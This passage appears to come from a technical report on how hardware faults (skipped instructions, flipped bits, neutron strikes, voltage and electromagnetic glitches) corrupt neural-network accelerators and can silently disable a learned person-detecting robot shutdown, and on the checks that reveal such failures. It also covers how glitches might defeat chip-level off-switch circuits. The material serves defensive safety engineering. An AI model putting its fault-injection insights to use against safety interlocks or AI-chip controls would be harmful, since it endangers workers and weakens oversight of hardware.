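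Neither the instruction-skip model nor the bit-flip model came from work on neural networks. The first suits a password check, where one step decides the outcome, and the second suits a memory cell hit by a particle. But a network's decision is spread over millions of multiplications, and an accelerator does many of them at once using shared control circuits. A fault model that ignores this can make a learned shutdown look more dangerous or much safer than it is.

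### One skipped instruction

A processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. A glitch during these steps can make the processor skip the instruction or carry out a different one in its place. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014) reports that experimenters had seen skips on several kinds of processor, using clock, electromagnetic and voltage glitches. The paper treats a skip as a special case of replacement, because replacing an instruction with one that has no useful effect amounts to skipping it.

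One skip can defeat a security check. The CHERI processor design, for example, attaches limits to the memory addresses a program uses and checks those limits before each access. *CHERI under Fault Injection* points out that a fault may disrupt only the check, so that the processor still carries out the access, but without any limit.

Real glitches often do more than skip a single instruction. In *Studying EM Pulse Effects on Superscalar Microarchitectures at ISA Level* (2019), which tested a processor that handles several instructions at once, most results were combinations of skipped instructions, repeated instructions and corrupted values. The damage also depends on which instruction is skipped. *On the Effect of Clock Frequency on Voltage and Electromagnetic Fault Injection* (2023) describes a test program that counted to 10,000 in a loop. One fault made it miss a single addition, so it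 finished at 9,999. Another made it leave the loop at 7,190. In two runs the total came out above 10,000, which a skipped addition cannot explain.

A neural network on a microcontroller is mostly loops of this kind. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) physically tested single instruction skips in a complete network, an early test of this type. They used magnetic pulses and a laser on a microcontroller that sorted small pictures of clothes into ten kinds. The reported dimensions imply about three million multiplications per picture, so losing one would rarely matter. They instead disturbed three steps where a skip seemed likely to do more harm. Without faults, the network labelled 77 of the 100 test pictures correctly.

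| Step disturbed | Immediate effect | Correct labels out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function in a later layer | A negative value stays negative instead of becoming zero | 74 with the laser, 61 with magnetic pulses |
| Constant added to one neuron's total | The neuron gets a wrong constant | 26 to 41 with the laser, 35 to 56 with magnetic pulses |
| Start of the loop over the first layer's filters | The program leaves the loop and computes nothing more in that layer | About 10, the same as guessing |

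Leaving the loop early did not always have such a large effect. The first layer has 32 filters (small patterns that the network looks for in the picture). In simulations on five sets of pictures, leaving the loop at the 17th filter, with almost half the layer's work undone, still gave 75% to 82% accuracy. Leaving it at the very start made the network repeat its answer to the previous picture, because the old results were still in memory and the later layers processed them again.

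If the detector in the robot cell repeats its previous answer, it could report an empty cell just as a worker steps in. But Gaine and colleagues note that the next prediction overwrites the old data. At ten frames a second, the worker would walk about 16 centimetres before that prediction.

The skip model exaggerates the danger to a learned shutdown mainly because a person detector makes a new decision on every frame. A device typically checks a password or firmware signature once, so an attacker needs only one well-timed skip. In the detector, a skip that disrupted the comparison with the threshold of 0.65 would affect one of 8,400 candidates in a single frame. A skip that ended the loop over the candidates early could leave most of them unchecked, but only for that frame. To do lasting harm, a skip would probably have to hit something that the program does once, such as loading the weights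 or setting up the accelerator.

An accelerator has few, if any, instructions like a microcontroller's. One command can start a whole block of multiplications or move a block of data, so losing a command should do far more damage than losing one multiplication. The 2023 results are therefore a better guide to the ordinary processor that applies the threshold than to the accelerator that computes the scores.

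### One flipped bit

The harm from a flipped bit depends on what the bit stands for. The usual 32-bit format for decimal numbers has one bit for the sign $s$, eight for an exponent $e$ and 23 for a fraction $f$. Together they give the value

$$v = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1+f)$$

In 32-bit floating point, a weight of 0.75 is $2^{-1} \times 1.5$, and its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If a fault flips the first of those eight bits, the stored exponent becomes 254 and the weight becomes about $2.6 \times 10^{38}$. Multiplying that by an input of 2 gives a number too large for the format. Flipping the last bit of the fraction instead changes the weight by 0.00000006, which makes no practical difference.

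Trained weights typically lie between −1 and 1, where the top exponent bit of a 32-bit float is always 0. About one random bit flip in 32 would hit that bit and make the weight extremely large.

An 8-bit network stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a fixed scale. With a scale of 1/128, the weight 0.75 becomes 96. The worst single-bit flip turns 96 into −32, which stands for −0.25. This is a serious error for one weight, but it cannot dominate the sum that the weight feeds into.

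This bound applies to the weights, though, and not to everything in an 8-bit accelerator. In the chip that Jonckers and colleagues simulated, products accumulate in 32-bit registers. The chip then divides each total by a power of two, rounds the result and clips it to the 8-bit range. Suppose the total is 5,000 and the chip divides by 128, so the correct result is 39. Of the 32 possible single flips in the total:

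- 6 disappear in the rounding
- 8 change the result by between 1 and 64
- 18 push the result to 127 or −128, the limits of the range.

This helps explain why faults in the 32-bit accumulating registers changed the label much more often than faults in the 8-bit registers. Clipping limits the size of a faulty result, but a result clipped to that limit can still cause errors in the next layer. The 32-bit registers became less sensitive as the simulated grid grew, so figures from the smallest grids may overstate the risk in a larger commercial chip.

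Jonckers and colleagues also counted faults that changed the network's scores without changing its label. In one digit-reading network, faults in the registers of the pooling stage (which shrinks each layer's output) changed only the scores in up to almost 18% of trials and hardly ever changed the label. The researchers class such faults as non-critical, which is reasonable for reading digits. But a person detector compares a score with a threshold, so a changed score can make it miss someone.

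*The Weight of a Bit* tested number formats with physical faults. The researchers loaded four megabytes of weights at a time into a memory chip, disturbed it with one magnetic pulse, and ran the network with the corrupted weights on an undisturbed graphics card. A pulse changed 6% to 7.5% of the bits on average, or at least two million bits. The share was similar across formats, so the large differences in accuracy came mainly from how each format responds to errors.

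The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly after a pulse hit the weights in different parts of the network. Guessing would give 0.1%.

| Network and format | No fault | First part hit | Middle hit | Last part hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 32-bit decimal | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| VGG-11, 16-bit decimal | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 62.84 |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2 | 0.15 | 68.14 | 54.13 |
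| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2 | 0.15 | 5.20 | 49.10 |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 68.8 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 6.37 |

The 32-bit network failed wherever the pulse hit. About 1.3% of the disturbed 32-bit weights became "not a number" (NaN), and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. The 8-bit VGG-11 was almost unaffected when the pulse hit its middle layers, but it failed completely when the pulse hit its first layers.

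The researchers attribute the difference to layer size. One layer of VGG-11 takes up about 98 megabytes in the 8-bit format, so a pulse altered only about 0.6% of its weights. The first layers are small enough to fit entirely within the four megabytes that the pulse disturbed. A compact detector whose weights all fit into a few megabytes would have no layer large enough to limit the damage in this way. The 8-bit format protects well against a single flipped bit but much less well against two million.

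Repeated pulses at the same spot corrupted the same addresses on different days, and whole rows of memory took on the same value. A simulator that scatters independent bit flips across the weights would not produce this pattern. The experiment also never disturbed the graphics card that ran the network, so it did not test faults in the computation.

### A detector in a neutron beam

The clearest test of the single-flip model used an object detector on working hardware. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues exposed two Nvidia server graphics processors (GPUs), a Tesla K40 and a Tesla V100, to neutron beams in Britain and the United States for *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022). The total exposure equaled more than 380,000 years of natural radiation. Errors occurred in fewer than one run per thousand, so two particles were unlikely to have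 contributed to the same error.

The processors ran several networks, including two versions of the YOLO object detector, on images that were partly street scenes with pedestrians. Crashes and hangs were more common than silently wrong outputs in every configuration. When the V100 ran YOLOv3, 27% of the silently wrong outputs with 32-bit numbers changed what the detector found, compared with 21% with 16-bit numbers.

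To see how such errors arise, the team also ran plain matrix multiplications, which make up 70% to 86% of the work in these networks. In most cases a single particle corrupted more than one number in the result, and the wrong numbers often formed a line or a rectangle. Rectangles appear when a fault disturbs the circuits that schedule work, which makes a whole block of the result wrong. But when the researchers flipped a single bit in software, exactly one number was wrong every time.

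They then compared four software fault models in YOLOv3 on the V100, injecting 2,000 faults of each kind for each number format:

- **A single flipped bit** in the result of one instruction had a vulnerability factor of 9.3% with 16-bit numbers and 2.9% with 32-bit numbers.
- **A random value** in place of one result caused a critical error in 26.9% and 39.0% of trials.
- **Random values across a group of 32 threads** that the GPU runs together caused a critical error in 45.7% and 50.1%.
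- **Zeros across such a group** had a vulnerability factor of 13.7% and 4.0%.

With 32-bit numbers, the four fault models together produced 8.66 times as many critical errors as single flips alone and came close to the beam result. Simulating only single flips would therefore have underestimated the detector's misdetections by a factor of more than eight. With 16-bit numbers, the four models together produced 3.53 times as many critical errors as single flips.

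The effect of error-correcting memory was further evidence against the single-flip model. It reduced silent errors but did not reduce critical ones proportionally. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues concluded that single flips in memory were not the leading cause of critical errors. Many of the critical errors must have begun in circuits that the error correction did not cover.

This is strong evidence that single flips understate how serious a real fault can be, but weaker evidence that the mixture of faults is right. The researchers injected equal numbers of the four kinds of fault, and nothing in the beam results shows that the four are equally common in practice. They also injected faults only into images on which the beam had already caused critical errors, which may have favoured images that are easy to get wrong. Their software could change an instruction's result but could not inject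 faults into parts of the chip such as memory buffers.

The factor of 8.66 applies to one detector on one server processor. A small accelerator may use 8-bit integers and have no groups of 32 threads. But it does have shared control circuits, so one fault could still corrupt many numbers at once.

### How far a fault spreads

Newer simulations model this spreading at the level of individual logic gates. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, used more than three million hours of simulator time to study defects in a data-centre GPU. Of 600 million wrong values, about half were zeros and only 1% were infinities or "not a number". When a fault flipped bits without producing one of these special values, it flipped only a single bit in less than 40% of cases.

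Faults in the control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one GPU processing block, while faults in the arithmetic circuits usually corrupted less. Exponent bits flipped less often than fraction bits, so the disastrous flip in the 0.75 weight example may be rarer than one in 32 in arithmetic circuits.

Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects, such as those from wear, rather than brief disturbances. They argue that the error patterns depend mainly on how the logic is connected, so other localised faults, including small delays, should produce similar patterns. The patterns are therefore plausible for a magnetic pulse, but less so for a voltage glitch, which is not localised.

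The effect of a zero depends heavily on where it appears. Zeros inside YOLOv3 did little harm compared with random values. But if all the person detector's final raw scores became zero, the formula would turn each into 0.5. That is below the threshold of 0.65, so the robot arm would keep running as if the cell were empty.

Many of the zeros in the simulation probably appeared because a fault stopped the GPU from writing a result, leaving the zeros that were already in memory. In a working detector, that memory might instead hold the scores from the previous frame. The detector would then behave much like the clothing network that repeated its last answer.

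A fault can spread through a small accelerator in ways specific to its hardware. In the grid that Tonetto and colleagues simulated, each multiplying unit has a control bit that makes it copy the running total from the unit above. The bit should stay off during a calculation. If a fault switches it on, the unit loses its own total, and because the bit travels down the column, every unit below loses its total too. A fault near the top of the grid therefore does the most damage. Errors can also spread sideways. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) found that registers passing inputs across a grid were unusually sensitive because one wrong input reached several columns.

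Many bit-flip studies leave out the control circuits. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025), for instance, covers only the arithmetic part of the accelerator, on the grounds that it takes up most of the chip's area. Area is a reasonable guide to how often particles hit each part, but not to how much harm they do there. The paper also ignores cases in which one particle flips several bits.

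### How long a fault lasts

A flipped bit in a control circuit can keep causing errors long after the disturbance ends. *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (2025) reports simulations of bit flips in the control modules of several circuits. On average, the control signals were wrong for more than 14,512 clock cycles in a circuit for convolution, a common operation in image networks, compared with about 15 in an encryption circuit. These are only two designs, but they suggest that experience with encryption chips is a poor guide to how long a fault lasts in an accelerator.

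Some errors, like the collapses on Intel's stick, continue after the image on which they began. Memon and colleagues attribute the long run of "bird" answers to state that the system did not refresh between images. A simulator that injects a fault, runs one image and then resets everything would record such an event as a single wrong answer.

Whether a fault persists can make a large difference to the estimated risk. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and reloads its network at the start of every eight-hour shift. A fault in a temporary value spoils one frame, while a persistent fault halfway through the shift spoils the remaining 144,000. Even if only one damaging fault in a thousand is persistent, that fault accounts for more than 99% of the spoiled frames.

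### Moving between kinds of disturbance

Some fault models, like the one Debnath and colleagues use, treat voltage glitches, electromagnetic pulses and radiation errors all as flipped bits. This makes designs easier to compare, but the faults have different physical causes.

A particle strike affects one spot, whether the logic there is fast or slow. A voltage drop affects everything on the same supply, starting with the signal paths that have the least timing slack. A magnetic pulse is localized near the coil, like a particle strike, but can cause timing errors there, like a voltage drop.

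*Electromagnetic fault injection* (2014) found signs of such timing errors in a microcontroller. Pulses changed both instructions and data on their way from permanent memory to the processor, much as clock and voltage glitches do. These faults need not alter the stored copy, so reading the memory again could give the correct value. But if the wrong value is a weight being loaded into an accelerator's working memory, the accelerator may keep using it until the next reload.

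The usual simulation corrupts one running total, but a voltage glitch in an accelerator could corrupt many at once. An accelerator contains many copies of the same multiplying circuit, all running at the same speed, so a voltage drop that makes one copy too slow may do the same to many others at the same moment, depending on the numbers they are handling. In an 8-by-8 grid, up to 64 running totals could go wrong together. A network can often tolerate one wrong total, but would be much less likely to tolerate 64.

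If the control processor and the data mover share the supply, the same glitch also reaches them and could hang the device. A voltage glitch might therefore cause more damage than a localised magnetic pulse, but with a smaller share of it silent. This would resemble the effect of the strong pulses that Kučerák and colleagues applied with a larger coil.

The fault injection method affects the results even when experimenters disturb the same step of the same program. In the clothing network, skips in the activation function reduced the number of correct labels by three with the laser and by 16 with magnetic pulses. The magnetic pulses sometimes turned positive values into zeros, which neither the laser nor the simulation did. They also froze or restarted the chip more often.

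Results can also vary on a single chip. In the study with the counting loop, two test programs went wrong at only one of the clock speeds. Kučerák and colleagues found that fault rates on Intel's stick varied when it got hot and slowed down, so they cooled it to keep the results comparable. A robot's accelerator in a warm cabinet would not have that cooling.

Kučerák and colleagues expect other disturbances to cause the same broad kinds of outcome they saw, from small errors to persistent collapses and hangs. They do not present their rates as a prediction of failures in service, and they write that magnetic pulses are no substitute for a neutron beam where one is feasible. Results from voltage glitching should be treated with the same caution.

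### Too pessimistic or too optimistic

Two of the main results seem to conflict. Single bit flips in software made the detector look too robust in the neutron study, but made networks look 5.3 times too fragile on average in the simulations by Tonetto and colleagues.

The two comparisons measure different things. Tonetto and colleagues counted how often a fault in the multiplying grid changed the label, and the hardware masks many such faults. The neutron study measured how serious errors were once they appeared, and it included faults in the scheduling circuits, which can corrupt a whole block of results.

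The ratio between the software and hardware rates varies from network to network, so dividing every software result by 5.3 would not correct the difference. For GoogLeNet, a classifier, the software rate was 1.6 times the hardware rate (0.97% against 0.61%). For DeiT-T, a small vision transformer (a newer type of network), it was 11 times the hardware rate (9.95% against 0.91%).

A software estimate can also be too high in total and still miss the worst failures. Suppose 1,000 faults strike an accelerator, 990 in the grid and 10 in its control circuits. At the average hardware rate of 0.55%, the grid faults cause about five wrong labels. If half of the control faults silently corrupt the output, they cause another five. At the average software rate of 2.98%, a simulation would predict about 30 wrong labels, three times the true total. Yet it would include none of the five caused by control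 faults, which are the most likely to last.

For a learned shutdown, the common simplifications probably bias an estimate as follows.

| Simplification | Estimated danger of a silent failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every injected flip reaches the network's numbers | Too high | Real circuits mask many faults |
| One skipped instruction decides the outcome | Too high | The detector decides again on the next frame |
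| 32-bit decimal weights stand in for 8-bit ones | Too high | Only the decimal format allows enormous values |
| Each fault corrupts one number | Too low | Shared circuits can corrupt a whole block |
| Control and data movement never fail | Too low | Correct weights can still produce wrong scores |
| Each fault ends with the current image | Too low | Corrupted settings or weights can last until a reload |
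| A voltage drop affects one circuit | Unclear | Wider damage may also cause more crashes |

Tests overestimate the danger mostly for brief arithmetic faults, which a detector can often correct on the next frame. They underestimate it for faults that affect many numbers or many frames, and those faults are more likely to leave a robot arm running while a worker is in the cell. A simulation would be more useful for testing a shutdown if it included control faults and ran for many frames after each one, even if that left time to test far fewer faults.

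## Whether built-in checks can reveal the failure

Faults that last for many frames are the most dangerous for a learned shutdown, but they also leave time for a check to find them. Kučerák and colleagues suggest a different check for each kind of failure they saw on Intel's stick: a watchdog for hangs, repeated test images for persistent collapses, and duplicate inference (running the network more than once and comparing the answers) for small losses of accuracy. All three work without changes to the stick's firmware. Other researchers have tried limiting the values inside the network and building checks into the chip.

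Most published detection rates come from simulated bit flips, so they share the weaknesses of that fault model. Only a few come from tests on physically disturbed hardware.

### Watchdogs for hangs

A watchdog needs the fewest resources of any check. In the trials on Intel's stick, it caught every device failure, partly because the researchers classed a trial as a device failure if no valid result arrived before the watchdog's time limit. Switching the power off and on restored the stick after each failure.

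That watchdog waited five seconds, which is fine in a laboratory but too long beside a robot arm. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers eight metres in that time. Kučerák and colleagues recommend a limit slightly longer than the slowest normal reply. For a detector that replies every tenth of a second, a limit of 0.3 seconds would reduce the distance to about half a metre.

The watchdog also has to keep running when the computer it monitors stops. In their neutron-beam tests, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used a software watchdog to detect crashed or stalled programs and a hardware watchdog to detect operating system hangs. In a robot cell, the safety controller could detect the operating system hangs.

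A watchdog that only checks whether a reply arrives would accept the results for an old frame. The host computer could number each frame and check that the reply carries the same number. This would catch driver software that returns old results, but not an accelerator that repeats its last results under a new number.

### Test images for persistent corruption

Intel's software has no function for reading weights from the stick, so the host can't find corrupted weights by comparing them with the originals. Kučerák and colleagues propose an indirect test in which the host regularly sends an image for which it stores the uncorrupted network's answer. If the new answer is different, the host reloads the network, which restored normal accuracy after every collapse in their trials.

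The researchers did not measure how often a single test image would reveal the failure, but their recordings allow a rough estimate. In 12 of the 22 recorded collapses, the network gave every image the same label, so almost any test image would reveal the failure. In the other 10, the network still agreed with its healthy copy on about 23% of images. One test image would therefore miss about a tenth of the 22 collapses.

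A damaged network that passes a test would probably pass again with the same image, because the corruption doesn't change between tests. Different images work better. If their results were independent, only about 1% of the partial collapses would pass tests on three different images. Comparing all the scores instead of just the top label should catch more, since a healthy accelerator using integer arithmetic should produce the same scores for the same image every time.

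The test image for a person detector has to contain a person, since a detector that no longer reports anyone would still pass a test that uses an image of an empty cell. The most useful image is probably one in which the detector only just recognises the person, because a small error can then push the score below the threshold.

Small persistent errors are much harder to find this way. In some of the trials with a minor loss, only one or two of the 512 images changed label, so a randomly chosen test image would have less than a 0.4% chance of revealing the error. Faults that last for a single frame are usually over before the next test.

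A chip designer can build a similar test into the accelerator. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) describes tests that run each time the multiplying grid loads a new block of weights. One test sends a 1 for every input, so each column adds up its weights. If a column holds 3, −1 and 4, the total should be 6. Another test sends −1s and should produce the same total with every bit reversed, which helps expose bits stuck at 0 or 1. Two more tests cover the circuits that select inputs and pass them across the grid.

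In gate-level simulations with three networks, the four tests found about 94% of permanent faults. A glitch that corrupts one running total leaves no permanent fault, so these tests would normally miss it. The column totals might also reveal weights that a glitch corrupted in memory, but Peltekis and colleagues did not measure that.

*One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2023) reports 100% fault coverage with a single test input and 0.0123 megabytes of extra memory. The method is for memristive crossbars, which, unlike ordinary accelerators, calculate inside the memory that holds the weights, so the result may not carry over.

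### How long a corruption stays hidden

If the host tests the detector every $T$ seconds and corruption is equally likely to begin at any moment, the corruption stays hidden for at most $T$ seconds, and $T/2$ on average, provided the next test catches it. The table is for a detector that processes ten images a second, with each test replacing one camera frame.

| Time between tests | Frames given up | Average hidden time | Distance a person walks in that time |
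|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10% | 0.5 seconds | 0.8 metres |
| 10 seconds | 1% | 5 seconds | 8 metres |
| 1 minute | 0.17% | 30 seconds | 48 metres |

If each test has an independent probability $c$ of catching the corruption, the average hidden time becomes

$$T\left(\frac{1}{c}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

For a partial collapse, $c$ is about 0.77. If the check used a different image every ten seconds, the collapse would stay hidden for about 8 seconds on average instead of 5. If it used the same image every time, it would detect 77% of such collapses after an average of 5 seconds, and the other 23% would stay hidden until someone reloaded the network.

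Most of the risk soon comes from corruption that the test never catches. The earlier example assumed one undetected dangerous failure per million hours. With a perfect test every ten seconds, the average probability that the interlock is broken would be about 1.4 in a billion. If the test misses a tenth of the failures and nothing else reveals them before the yearly inspection, the average rises to about 4.4 in 10,000, roughly 300,000 times as high. Testing every second instead would make no noticeable difference to that average.

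Reloading the network at the start of every eight-hour shift would help far more. If a reload repairs all the failures that the test misses, it reduces the remaining risk by a factor of about 1,100, and it works without detecting anything.

### Limits on values inside the network

A fault that turns a small number into an enormous one is easy to recognise. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) ran fault-free networks on training images and recorded the smallest and largest values at selected layers. They then treated any value outside those limits as a sign of a fault when the network was in use. They wanted evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose.

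They tested the limits on three image classifiers by flipping single bits in simulated 32-bit networks. The check flagged about 99% or more of the faults that silently changed a label. Most flagged faults had changed the label, but in one network, VGG-16, 18% of the flags for faults in intermediate values were false alarms.

In a traffic-camera example, faults in intermediate values most often turned an object into "background", much like a person detector missing a worker. Replacing out-of-range values with zero prevented more than 91% of the most common dangerous mistakes of this kind. The researchers also checked for infinities and "not a number" values, and assumed that a real system would respond with a fallback such as an emergency stop. The same check would protect the robot cell if a person score became "not a number" and failed the comparison with 0.65.

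The high detection rate depends heavily on the fault model. Flipping the top exponent bit caused more than 99% of the silent errors from corrupted weights. Many embedded accelerators use 8-bit weights, which have no exponent, so the limits would have less to detect on that hardware.

The recorded collapses on Intel's stick suggest the same weakness. Range checks on the final scores would have caught the 12 collapses in which scores reached the limit of the number format, but missed the 10 in which scores stayed in their normal range. Those 10 are also the ones a single test image might miss, so using both checks adds less protection than their separate detection rates suggest.

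Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, looked for smaller changes. They summarised the values in a layer by their percentiles and trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no rules, to recognise unusual patterns. Monitoring two or three layers was enough for object detectors such as YOLOv3. The monitor also picked up noise, blur and poor contrast in the images, which a hardware sensor would not detect.

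The check caught about 98% of the harmful errors, again with simulated bit flips, and about 96% of its alarms were correct. It increased computing time by 0.3% to 1.6% for the object detectors, 10.7% for ResNet-50, and 53.8% for AlexNet, a small classifier.

The test data contained about two faulty cases for every fault-free one, but nearly every frame in a working robot cell is fault-free. The published figures imply a false alarm on roughly 8% of fault-free frames, or nearly one a second at ten frames a second. A manufacturer would probably have to wait for several alarms in a row before stopping the arm, so some brief faults would not trigger a stop.

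Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, propose putting such a monitor on the chip. Hardware counters would collect statistics from every layer, such as the share of values near zero. A very small neural network would compare them with statistics recorded from the healthy model to check for problems.

The results again come from simulated bit flips, and they vary with the bit:

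- Exponent bits: 95% to 98% detection accuracy
- The sign bit: 90% to 93%
- Fraction bits: 70% to 75%.

Fraction flips usually do little damage, so missing some of them matters less. The reported accuracy for a single random flip is 91.3%, but based on the list, it should be about 79% if flips are spread evenly over all 32 bits, 23 of which belong to the fraction. The tests may have used different networks or chosen the bits differently. The results for 8-bit versions of the image networks are more relevant to embedded chips, and accuracy there stayed above 95%.

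The small on-chip network has an estimated overhead of less than 4% in chip area, less than 3% in energy and about 10% in time per image. Rahaman and colleagues state that the detection rates come instead from a larger group of models running in software on a graphics card. So nobody has shown the high detection rate and the low overhead in the same device.

### Running the network twice

Smaller errors may leave every internal statistic looking normal, so Kučerák and colleagues recommend duplicate inference on separate hardware to catch them. Comparing the outputs of two accelerators can reveal a disagreement, and a third allows a majority vote, but this requires extra devices and adds some delay.

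Running the network twice on one accelerator is cheaper and should reveal a brief arithmetic fault, which is unlikely to occur twice in the same way. It would not reveal corrupted weights, because both runs would use them and give the same wrong answer.

*NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by keeping two networks with the same structure but separately trained weights. It averages their outputs, which gives a more accurate answer than either network alone. It also stores the sum of each pair of weights. For example, if the weights are 3 and 5, the stored sum is 8. If a fault changes the 3 to a 7, the sum no longer matches. A checksum for each network (a total of all the weights in a layer) then shows which network is damaged, and subtracting 5 from 8 restores the 3.

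The method ran on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer, while software flipped bits in the stored weights. It detected faults 40.3% faster than a system with three identical copies of the network, and its accuracy was 4.2% higher on average. It needed about 201% more memory than an unprotected network, about the same as keeping three copies. It can repair any number of flipped bits as long as they affect only one of the two networks in each layer. The tests excluded faults in the processor's logic, in the program and in temporary results, so the detection rate for a voltage glitch is unknown.

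They wanted to keep a device such as an outdoor surveillance camera working without interruption, so the undamaged network runs alone until there is time for the repair. A robot arm can instead stop during the repair. One of the simpler methods in their comparison kept only a checksum and a clean copy of the weights on disk, and needed less than 2% more memory. It sometimes missed deadlines while reloading, which is a drawback for a camera but acceptable for an arm that is standing still. The simpler method may therefore be better for a learned shutdown, if the host can read the accelerator's memory.

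It is also safer for the shutdown to stop the arm when any detector reports a person than to rely on a majority vote. With majority voting, two damaged detectors that report an empty cell would outvote an undamaged one that detects a worker. Stopping on a single report will, however, cause more needless stops.

Agreement that a cell is empty is weak evidence that both detectors work. Two collapsed detectors might output different labels, such as "chair" and "dog", and still both report that nobody is there. Comparing their full scores, rather than only their decisions, would reveal the difference.

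### Checks built into the chip

The strongest physical result comes from an accelerator chip designed at MIT. In *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* (2023), Maji, Lee and colleagues presented it as the first manufactured neural-network chip with this kind of protection. Their example application was a smartcard that recognises thumbprints.

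One part of the design protects the weights as they travel from outside memory to the chip. The last bit of each 8-bit weight becomes a *parity bit*, set so that the weight always contains an even number of 1s. This hardly affects accuracy, because the last bit changes the weight's value so little. On its own, parity misses any error that flips two bits of the same weight. The designers therefore encrypt the weights in blocks of 64. If a fault changes an encrypted block, decryption scrambles the whole block, and each weight then has about a one-in-two chance of passing the parity check. The chance that all 64 pass is

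$$0.5^{64} \approx 5 \times 10^{-20}$$

The chip checks its input data in the same way. These checks should work however many bits a disturbance flips between the memory and the chip. They do not cover weights that change after the chip has decrypted and checked them.

To detect errors in the calculation itself, the chip uses its encryption circuit as a sensor. The circuit keeps running beside the multipliers and checks its own results. A disturbance wide enough to cause errors in the multipliers will probably cause errors in the encryption too, and the failed check raises an alarm.

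The researchers first switched the protection off and searched for the place where magnetic pulses did the most harm. With the protection on, the chip detected all the errors in 100,000 attempts each against the stored model, the inputs and the calculations. The protection increased area by 5.9% and energy per operation by 37%. The paper gives no false-alarm rate.

A later journal version, *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks*, covers clock glitches as well as magnetic pulses. This makes the evidence more relevant to voltage glitches, because clock and voltage glitches violate the same timing condition. But someone who buys a finished accelerator can't add such protection, so it is an option only for chip makers and their large customers.

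### When a check shares the power supply

The MIT design benefits from having the check close to the calculation, because its encryption circuit must be exposed to the same disturbance as the multipliers, as it would be in a voltage glitch on a shared supply. But if the multipliers have less timing slack than the encryption circuit, a mild voltage drop could make their totals wrong without disrupting the encryption or triggering an alarm. The alarm that Zussa and colleagues tested avoided this problem because they designed it to trip before the other logic failed.

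Other sensors monitor the power supply directly. *Programmable RO (PRO)* (2021) describes small oscillating circuits that act as sensors across a chip. In a physical test, the researchers placed 36 of them on an FPGA and switched on hundreds of high-power circuits nearby to create a local voltage disturbance. The sensors located the disturbance, but the chip was running encryption, not a neural network.

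This kind of sensor detects the disturbance but not its effect on the calculation. Many dips will do no harm, so stopping the arm for each one could often interrupt it needlessly. The host could instead respond to an alarm by immediately running a test image or reloading the network, so that corruption from a detected dip would not stay hidden until the next scheduled test.

Most other checks need working hardware to raise an alarm. Rahaman and colleagues argue that an attacker who can corrupt the weights cannot corrupt their monitor in the same way. Their main example is Rowhammer, an attack in which software accesses rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The weights are stored in that kind of memory, while the monitor uses a few kilobytes of a different kind inside the accelerator. This is a good argument that the monitor can withstand Rowhammer, but it does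 not apply to a glitch on the accelerator's power supply, which would also reach the monitor.

They add that three copies of the monitor's small network would increase the area by less than 4%. Three copies on one power supply could still fail together. The delay in a lockstep processor is meant to reduce this common-cause problem.

Checks on the host computer have the same weakness if the host and accelerator share a supply. Intel's stick draws power from the host's USB port. The magnetic pulses disturbed only the stick, so the watchdog's perfect record does not show how it would perform if a voltage glitch also reached the host. A watchdog in a separately powered safety controller would be more trustworthy, and the same controller could check the answers to the test images.

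Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, makes a bolder argument for redundancy, proposing to build thousands of small off-switch circuits into each AI chip to prevent unauthorised use. Each circuit would block an essential operation unless it had recently received a valid licence. Glitching one circuit might be feasible, but an attacker would have to defeat thousands without breaking the chip. Since a voltage glitch could affect many circuits at once, Petrie suggests that they run their checks at random times and include glitch detectors.

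Nobody has tested the design, and it concerns permission to use a chip, not the detection of people near a machine. Its circuits only have to verify whether a licence is valid, which is easier than checking a learned shutdown, where the check has to recognise a wrong person-detection score that looks normal.

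## What the counts from a test campaign can support

To find out whether such checks help, a manufacturer can disturb the machine many times, with and without them, and compare the failure counts. But a count such as 79 failures in 256 trials supports fewer conclusions than it seems to.

### The margin of error

The 79 comes from Intel's stick. Kučerák and colleagues applied 256 magnetic pulses while ResNet-50 was classifying images, and 79 of them caused a persistent collapse, a rate of 31%. If the trials are independent, an approximate 95% confidence interval for a rate $p$ measured over $n$ trials is

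$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here the second term is 0.057, so the interval runs from 25% to 37%. If the researchers repeated the whole set of 256 trials many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

That true rate applies only to one stick running one network, with one kind of pulse applied at one spot. The interval accounts only for chance variation in those 256 trials.

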